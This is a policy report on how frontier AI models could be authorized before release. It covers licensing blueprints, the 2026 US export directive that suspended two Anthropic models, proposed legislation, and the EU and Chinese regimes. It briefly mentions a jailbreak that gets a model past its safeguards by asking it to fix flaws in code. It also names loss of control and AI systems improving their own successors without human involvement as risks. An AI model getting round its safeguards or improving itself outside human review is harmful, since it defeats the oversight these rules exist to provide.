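# National and International Authorization of Frontier AI: Regulatory Arbitrage, Shared Standards and the Centralisation of Power

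## What it means to authorize a frontier AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Under an authorization regime, a developer needs permission from a public authority to release such a model or keep it in use. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes new aircraft designs and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes new medicines. Each agency examines the maker's test results and decides whether the product may go on sale. Since 2023, some researchers, senators and heads of AI companies have proposed similar treatment for the most capable AI models. These proposals leave open whether one state, an international body, or several states that check each other should hold this power.

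*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, presented licensing as a preventive alternative to penalties after the fact. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed blueprint based mainly on aircraft certification, defined approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval. Under this definition, approval rests on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Because approval must be explicit, a regulator's inaction has the same effect as a refusal.

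### Authorization and the milder tools

Public debate often confuses licensing with other ways governments oversee developers. These differ from licensing in who has to act first and in what happens if the authority says nothing.

| Tool | Who must act first | If the authority stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorization | The developer applies and supplies evidence | The model stays unreleased |
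| Registration | The developer enters itself or its model in an official record | The developer may release once it has registered |
| Notification | The developer tells the authority about a planned training run or release | The developer goes ahead, at once or after a waiting period |
| Transparency duty | The developer publishes or files information | The developer goes ahead |
| Voluntary review | The developer chooses whether to offer the model for testing | The developer goes ahead |
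| Liability | An injured party or a public lawyer sues after harm | The release has already happened; courts can still award damages |

A notification requirement can develop into a requirement for approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which models its proposed institutions on nuclear governance, outlines a path that begins with companies notifying the government of planned training runs. Regulators would later require a risk assessment before each run, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those already required for nuclear plants. Eventually, regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A company could file much the same documents at each stage, but it would have to wait for an answer only under preapproval.

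Deadlines can reduce an approval requirement to a veto. *Certified Safe* recounts that the US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that amendments in 1962 extended this to 180. If a statute lets a product go on sale once such a period runs out, the authority can stop it only by objecting in time. A licensing law for AI has to specify whether a missed deadline counts as approval, because an understaffed office will miss deadlines.

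A company can meet a transparency duty without getting anyone's permission to deploy a model, though such duties are easily mistaken for authorization. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulatory frameworks, including one from the European Commission, require companies to give their reasons for deploying a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that companies disclose how much time outside testers had with a model and whether the developer paid them, partly because people may read test results as an assurance of safety.

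California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined disclosure with liability. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages. Neither duty would have made developers wait for approval. The federal order of June 2026 is milder still. It invites developers to share models with government evaluators and bars any interpretation of this as a licensing requirement, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper.

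A state can also exercise de facto licensing by using pressure or general powers to control releases without a licensing statute. *Certified Safe* similarly argues that a regulator that can force a recall effectively controls the decision to launch a product, whatever the statute calls that power.

### What an authority can approve

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a model into hardware, training and deployment, and gives an example of a licence for each. Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would apply for permission to train a model in one of them, and apply again before offering it to customers. A state could also issue a single licence for the whole process, or attach conditions about training to a deployment licence.

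Anderljung and colleagues used a simpler division between deployment and development licences. To get and keep a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, much as a drug maker must properly test a drug before selling it. A development licence would cover earlier work and might require security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Their reasons for considering both still hold up well. Thieves can take a model before its release. Companies use new models internally and test them on crowdworkers, so development and deployment overlap. Some developers may never offer a model to the public and instead sell what it produces.

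Approval at the development stage is less common but has precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, undergo security assessments and submit to inspection. Anderljung and colleagues still did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing was suitable only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other tools seemed inadequate.

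*Certified Safe* turned the idea into a procedure. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would supervise a model through five phases, and the developer could enter each new phase only with the agency's approval:

1. **Ideation.** The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Only projects above 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps in training) go further, with some room for exceptions.
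2. **Before training.** The developer submits the model's design, a timetable, its safety and security measures, and forecasts of what the model will be able to do at intermediate checkpoints. Training may begin once the agency has verified these and granted a training authorization.
3. **Training.** The agency compares each checkpoint with the forecast and can halt the run if the model proves far more capable than expected. Meanwhile the two sides write a list of requirements for release and a plan of tests to meet them.
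4. **Showing compliance.** The developer runs the tests. The agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model, and a board of officials and independent experts decides. Approval specifies the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal.
5. **After deployment.** The developer retests the model and reports incidents, and the agency inspects. It can suspend or revoke the approval.

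The compute threshold for entry is the weak part of this design, as *Certified Safe* concedes. Algorithms become more efficient and chips become cheaper, so a fixed amount of computation produces more capability and costs less each year. Training a model with the capabilities the threshold represented cost more than $150 million in 2024. *Certified Safe* projected that this would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. The agency would want to raise the threshold to keep its caseload manageable, but also to lower it to avoid missing dangerous models.

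Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that a law should target firms instead of models. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the computation it used while answering a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. It is also unclear whether a count of training computation should include failed runs or the computation that generates synthetic training data. Some dangers, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or sabotage by an employee, do not come from any one model.

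One proposal would regulate developers that spend above a set amount, for example $1 billion a year, on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. It compares developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure inside the firm, and contrasts both with drug makers, whose pills usually stay the same after they ship. A firm might split itself up to stay below the threshold, but the proposal suggests courts could deal with that because company and banking law already have tests for related entities. It is more tentative about small developers. If dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, a rule based on high spending will miss the small developers that have them, and the proposal admits to having no very good answer.

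The proposal specifies who the rules cover but not what they require, which could range from disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants. If it were combined with licensing, an authority would approve developers to build or release frontier models, rather than approve individual models. Approving developers should stay useful for longer than a computation threshold. But it is a blunt way to stop one bad release, because withdrawing approval would also remove the firm's safe products. Aviation uses both kinds of approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the FAA certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies.

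### Why act before release, and why not

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep throat drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time the FDA retrieved the remaining stock. The disaster led to a 1938 law that made firms submit evidence of safety before sale, and *Certified Safe* uses it to argue that regulation of frontier AI should not wait for a similar disaster.

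Smith notes that liability applies only after harm has occurred. *Certified Safe* adds that a large enough harm would bankrupt the company responsible, so the threat of damages cannot make it weigh the full risk. Negligence is also hard to prove when nobody understands the models well. A firm that follows industry custom is unlikely to be liable, so it has little reason to invent better safeguards.

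The FDA's inspectors could collect the bottles, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after publishing them, because anyone can download and modify copies. The difficulty of recall is therefore a strong argument for licensing models with published weights. It is a weaker argument for licensing models that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can switch those off. For these hosted models, a power to suspend them quickly might prevent much of the harm that a licence would, though it would not undo harm from the first days of use. Theft of weights is also irreversible, but a deployment licence comes too late to prevent it, so a licensing system meant to prevent theft must also control development.

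Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, doubts that requiring safety tests before release would work, because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses, and the technology moves so fast. His paper is mostly about the limits of national power and gives this objection only one sentence, but advocates of licensing provide support for it. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was in its infancy and that leading developers kept discovering safety problems after release. *Certified Safe* lists designing reliable experiments among its main unsolved difficulties. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and argue that no model is safe in itself, because safety depends on the systems around it and on constant monitoring.

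Weak tests lead to false approvals, which permit dangerous models, and false refusals, which block safe ones. Suppose that 200 models come up for approval, that 10 are dangerous, and that the tests judge nine in ten models of either kind correctly. The authority stops nine dangerous models, admits one, and blocks 19 safe ones. This is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more harm than the loss of about two safe models. If only two of the 200 are dangerous, the authority blocks eleven safe models for each dangerous one it stops. Much of the disagreement about licensing is over how common dangerous models are and how bad the worst release would be, and nobody has measured either precisely.

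Delay adds to the burden of authorization, because an application has the effect of a refusal until it is decided. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, and no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year. An 11-month review would use up nearly all of such a lead. The blueprint tries to save time by planning the tests during training, and it expects few applicants at once, but it still lists delay among the hard problems.

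Koonin would instead require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a government body could inspect in confidence and use to demand mitigations. He warns that such paperwork can become "compliance theater". His alternative also seems closer to licensing than he suggests, since a body that can insist on a fix before launch can delay the launch.

### Four places to put the decision

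An authorization regime also needs someone to run it, and there are four main arrangements:

- **Home-state control:** the state where the developer is based decides, and its decision can bind the developer worldwide.
- **Market-access control:** a state makes its approval a condition of offering a model in its territory, wherever the developer built it.
- **An international authority:** states give a common body the power to issue permissions or to supervise those who do.
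- **Reciprocal verification:** states check each other's compliance with agreed rules, and no common authority issues permissions.

An imaginary model, Kestrel, has a developer that is headquartered in country A and wants customers in both A and B. Under home-state control, the developer applies to A. If A refuses or does not respond, Kestrel stays off the market in B as well. If A approves, Kestrel can be sold in B even if no official there has examined it. The developer might try to escape a strict regulator in A by moving to country C while still selling to customers in A. That would be jurisdiction shopping, a form of regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm arranges its activity to fall under a less demanding jurisdiction's rules while keeping the benefits of the stricter one.

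Now suppose that A requires no approval and B practises market-access control. The developer can sell Kestrel in A immediately, but can't sell it in B until B approves it. If the developer publishes the weights in A, people in B can download them anyway. If both countries require approval, the developer has to satisfy two authorities. A and B could make this easier by adopting the same requirements (harmonisation) or by accepting each other's approvals (mutual recognition). But if both rely on the same faulty test, both may approve Kestrel when it is dangerous, which would be a correlated failure.

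If an international authority licenses models directly, the developer files one application, and a false refusal or false approval of Kestrel takes effect in every member country. The authority could instead practise jurisdictional certification, in which it certifies that A's regulation meets a common standard and leaves A to assess Kestrel and deal with the developer.

Under reciprocal verification, A and B agree on the safeguards that a model like Kestrel must have. A makes the developer comply by whatever domestic means it chooses, and inspectors from B check that A has done so. The inspectors have no licence to revoke. If they find a breach, B can protest, or suspend its own commitments where the agreement allows. If they raise no objection and A's own law allows it, Kestrel goes on sale.

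## Authorization by the developer's home state: the United States in 2026

No American statute in 2026 required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Even so, Anthropic withdrew two models in June after a directive from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI postponed the general release of a model because officials asked it to. Both companies are based in the United States and have customers worldwide, so these decisions also took effect in countries whose governments had no say in them.

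### The voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for public release and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies. The White House then prepared an executive order on early government access to such models.

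President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but put it off because he did not like "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) connected the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. One point of dispute was the length of the review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

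Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while still working on the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the whole delay can run longer than 30 days, because the public usually gets a model only after the partner phase.

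The review covers much less than the licensing schemes of 2023 and 2024 would have. Models qualify for it based on their cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under review. The order leaves the agencies to set the threshold and gives them no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that dangerous models could go undetected if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

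Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer therefore could not rely on the disclaimer in court to stop the Commerce Department from using its export powers, which the department did ten days later.

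### The directive of 12 June

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was essentially the same model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards before the launch.

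Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers and left its other models running.

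Officials seem to have acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company also objected to treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so this standard would stop nearly every new release.

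Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays a somewhat different account that an official gave the news site Axios. The official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If officials mainly wanted time to repair government networks, the narrowness of this jailbreak mattered less than how soon any attacker might gain access to the model's full abilities, and Anthropic's rebuttal does not really answer that concern. But the account comes from one unnamed official, and Anthropic is the main public source for what the directive contained, so outsiders have little evidence from either side.

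On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the ban by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then, ordinary customers had gone without Fable 5 for at least 18 days.

### How an export control became a release veto

The directive formally barred only foreigners and did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. But American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export ban can apply to a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as to a customer in Toronto. Anthropic's access controls could not separate US citizens from everyone else, so the only sure way to cut off every foreigner was to cut off all users.

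Transformer argues that the government knew this and used export law to block Fable 5 for Americans as well. The official's remark about keeping the model locked down supports that reading but does not prove it. Whatever the intention, the department made the same kinds of decisions as a licensing authority. In effect, it refused two models, approved one of them for selected users, and then approved both for everyone.

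The method is also fast. HSF Kramer compares the episode to the "is informed" letters of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which impose a licence requirement on a particular company for a particular product. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China. The bureau can send one without writing a general rule or publishing a threshold, and it can reverse itself just as quickly. Until June 2026 the government had aimed AI export controls mostly at chips and other hardware. HSF Kramer describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

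This veto is less dependable than it looked in June, because it worked only as long as Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to evaluate whether they need controls to check it, and Anthropic has already changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. A developer that could verify nationality would respond to the next directive by blocking foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. The order would then not keep a dangerous model from an American criminal. It would also come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published.

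The legal limits of the power are unclear, partly because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue, claiming that the loss of the models had significantly harmed its business. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice for a single developer, but if every developer follows it, the courts can decide how far the power extends only when customers like Legion sue.

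### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. It said it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch, and promised to work with the government towards general availability. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wants Congress to take control of the matter, collects these statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

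OpenAI held back a finished model for about 12 days in response to a request. None of these accounts mentions a formal order, so the company had no document to appeal.

Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies until 1 August to complete the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the administration declined to publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many of its details remained confidential. By 3 September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know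 which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

That last question matters a good deal to other countries. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the framework now prevents such early access, American officials may be the only ones who can examine an American model before its worldwide release.

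There is a fair case for keeping the cyber benchmark secret, because a published set of tests could help attackers, and a developer could train its model to pass them. It is harder to see why the government should hide its deadlines, its grounds for requesting a delay, or the name of the official who decides. Developers need that information to plan a release, and it would help an attacker very little.

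### Whether this amounts to licensing

Transformer called the directive a licensing regime within days, and "the worst version of one", because the government had acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion by a longer route. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime. Taken together, however, the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. In the Center's view, the June directive works as an implicit threat behind every later request. (Conner wrote both this article and the one of 13 October, so they count as one voice.)

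Other readers of the order disagree. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes the review as expressly voluntary and separate from any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The Congressional Research Service, writing after the directive, also judged that the order stops short of licensing and continues a federal approach that relies on voluntary testing and existing powers. On this reading, a developer that skips the review breaks no law. The directive used powers that the order neither created nor enlarged, addressed a specific concern about two models, and ended in under three weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request from a government that is also a major customer of the industry, as companies often do.

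This is correct about the text of the order, but it explains the two companies' behaviour less well. OpenAI had a model ready but waited for an answer that a voluntary review does not require. Two weeks earlier, another company had lost access to its own product with 90 minutes' warning. HSF Kramer, which advises companies rather than campaigning for a new law, also concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the review.

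Anthropic's case is more complicated because the company did take part in the review. It gave the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with officials on its safeguards. If the official who spoke to Axios is right, it then refused an informal request to pause, and the directive followed. Joining the review therefore did not protect Anthropic, and refusing one request may have prompted the directive. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for what happened in June and July, except that a licensing authority can block a model by doing nothing, whereas these officials had to make a request or issue an order. Two cases are also a small sample. The best evidence would come from a developer that declined the review and released a covered model anyway.

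The government had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over military uses of the company's models, and Transformer could not tell whether the administration issued the directive out of concern for safety or to hurt the company. The government had published no test or threshold that anyone could check the directive against.

### What a statute would change

Anthropic's statement of 12 June repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a process earlier that month in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company had published an accompanying framework. This was a change from its earlier position, when it backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, arguing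 that nobody yet knew the risks well enough to write precise rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei thought that Mythos Preview had changed this.

The June framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computation threshold is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*, but the financial test would exclude most small developers. Anthropic wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computation threshold with one based on capabilities. Like the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, the framework could still miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

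Qualified third parties would test covered models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a model or pull it from the market. Developers would also publish a safety framework and, at least twice a year, a report on the risks their models pose. They would have to tell the agency about a serious security incident within 15 days.

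On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further with what he called an "early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a report in the Japanese press, sets out in some detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before general release. They would disclose serious incidents.
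2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party with a government licence, would do the testing. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authority could stop its training, its internal use or its release under a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access close to that of an employee.
4. **A waiting period.** After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait.
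5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authority could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own code and training and build their successors without human involvement. It is meant to give human researchers time to study a model before that model helps build the next one. A licence for public release would not cover this internal use.

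| | Federal practice since June | Anthropic's framework, June | Amodei's principles, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A classified threshold for cyber capability; the directive gave no public criterion | A model above 10^25 operations, from a developer with large AI revenue or research spending | A developer at or near the frontier |
| Tester | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | Qualified third parties | Government agencies or third parties with a government licence |
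| Power to block | Export directives and informal requests | An agency can block or pull a model | An authority can stop training, internal use or release |

Amodei supports some of this with voluntary steps. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work falls behind. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The trial will probably show whether such a rule is workable inside a company, but very little about what a company would lose from a 90-day wait.

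The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of these principles but doubts that the first two would have much force. The leading companies already test their models and bring in outsiders to do so. The value of a risk report depends on who decides what it must contain and whether it is good enough, and a developer could satisfy the wording of the requirement without doing the work. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety document for California's law and following a different one. He also finds that companies have given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This seems the objection most worth pursuing, because the power to block matters only if the tester can see enough to object, and a company that controls the tester's access has some control over the verdict.

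Sacks criticizes the idea from the opposite side. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a very friendly portrait, quotes his August remarks on a plan he attributes to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He calls it a "FINRA for AI", after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks thinks self-regulation would be a "fig leaf" for a new agency that tests and approves models before release. He expects queues like those at a motor vehicle office, years of delay like those for drugs and aircraft, and a Chinese victory in the meantime. Because Sacks opposes the plan, his description is a poor guide to what Hassabis wants. His worry about queues is reasonable, though a statute could reduce it by setting a firm deadline.

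OpenAI has moved some way towards Amodei's position. It followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, a promise that thezvi praises, though he doubts how well the companies have kept it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, Amodei's outline for legislation has more detail and clearer limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google and other large companies.

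Members of Congress have produced several bills, most of them less developed than Anthropic's framework or narrower in purpose:

- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they take part. A duty to take part in testing is weaker than a veto, unless the law also settles what follows from a bad result.
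- **The Great American AI Act.** In July 2026 this was still a discussion draft. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an outline of transparency rules, assessments and security tests for frontier models.
- **The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.** The Center for American Progress welcomed both, soon after their introduction, as early attempts to deal with the problems that the summer had exposed.
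- **A ban on superintelligence.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Casar repeated the call on the day of Amodei's essay, because he thinks that slowing development is not enough.

None of these had given the United States a licensing authority by the autumn. In October, the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* called for Anthropic to delay its sale of shares until Congress had passed a system of licensing, independent testing, liability and financial guarantees, and objected that none of this existed. Anthropic went public on 19 November. The government did have a voluntary commitment that six AI and chip companies had signed at the White House on 29 September.

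The Center for American Progress makes the most useful proposals on appeals. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a model for a short time, but it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision. It also wants these protections to apply whatever legal authority the president uses, which is probably the most important condition. Otherwise, even if Congress passed a licensing law with deadlines and hearings, the Commerce Department could bypass them by sending a letter under another law that stops a developer from offering a licensed model.

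The bills and plans also have to settle what happens to state law. Some in Washington want a federal act to preempt the states, which would stop them from making their own rules on the same subject. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He would also leave liability in place, so a company that complied with every AI regulation could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. thezvi agrees about frontier models but would accept preemption on more ordinary subjects such as deepfakes and content labels. A floor lets states protect the public if Congress passes a weak law. But a developer with federal approval could still face stricter requirements in California, which removes some of the convenience of a single national gatekeeper.

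None of these plans would bind rivals abroad. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Among American companies, a 90-day wait could erase a leader's whole lead if its competitors did not have to wait too, which is a good reason to put the rule in a statute. A 90-day wait that stopped all progress would also use up between a quarter and a half of the lead over Chinese developers, who would not have to wait. The actual loss would be smaller, because the wait restricts only the use of a new model to improve its successor. To address this gap, Amodei proposes keeping tight controls on chip exports while the United States seeks an agreement with China on safety.

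## Authorization as a condition of entering a market: China and the European Union

When the US directive cut off European customers' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the European Commission could do little about it. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, the Commission studied the consequences and asked that emergency measures "not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission does have power over what companies offer in the EU, wherever they built it. Since 2023, China has used a similar power over AI services offered to the public.

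Under market-access control, a developer in San Francisco that wants customers in Paris has to follow EU rules, whether or not its home government agrees. If it breaks them, it can lose those customers or face a fine based on its worldwide revenue.

A developer's home state can inspect its offices, stop a training run, and keep a model from customers everywhere, but it has no power over a model that a foreign rival builds. A state that controls access to its market can regulate the foreign rival too, but it usually gains real leverage over a model only when the developer wants to sell it there. That may be months after the developer began using the model internally. If the developer never wants to sell it there, the state has very little leverage.

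This kind of power is also limited, because a state can keep a model out but cannot make anyone offer it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes the result in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Politico had spoken to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it, although no licensing law gave the institute access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to the successor model, Mythos 5, in September, after five months of negotiations according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

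### China's filing regime

China regulates generative AI through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023 and are administered by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The first draft of the Measures would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final Article 17 requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023).

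That phrase, which refers to services that can shape public opinion or move people to act together, is older than the Measures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the country's AI rules, traces it through the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media. Regulators read it broadly, so a company that plans to open a chatbot to the general public should expect to file.

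The procedure has roughly four steps:

1. The provider assesses its own service or hires someone to do it, and writes a report on the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province or city, and normally supplies its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account through which officials can try the service.
3. The local office reviews the file, tests the service, and may send the provider back to fix problems. It then passes the application to the CAC.
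4. If the CAC accepts the application, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list. The provider has to display the number to users.

A company whose product simply calls a model that has already been through this can use a shorter procedure, registration with the local office.

Assessors use TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, and the national standard that succeeded it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least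 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

These thresholds suit a content regulator. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude or politically awkward. That standard would be poor for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because one useful answer might be enough. The regime therefore shows that a state can run a permission system for AI at scale, but it provides much less evidence about whether a state can recognise a dangerous frontier model.

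For the services it covers, the filing scheme is a full authorization regime, although the word "filing" suggests a notification and the Measures do not call it a licence. A covered service has to wait for its filing number, and the Measures set no deadline after which a filing is approved by default. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert classes the scheme under "Authorisation, registration and licensing".

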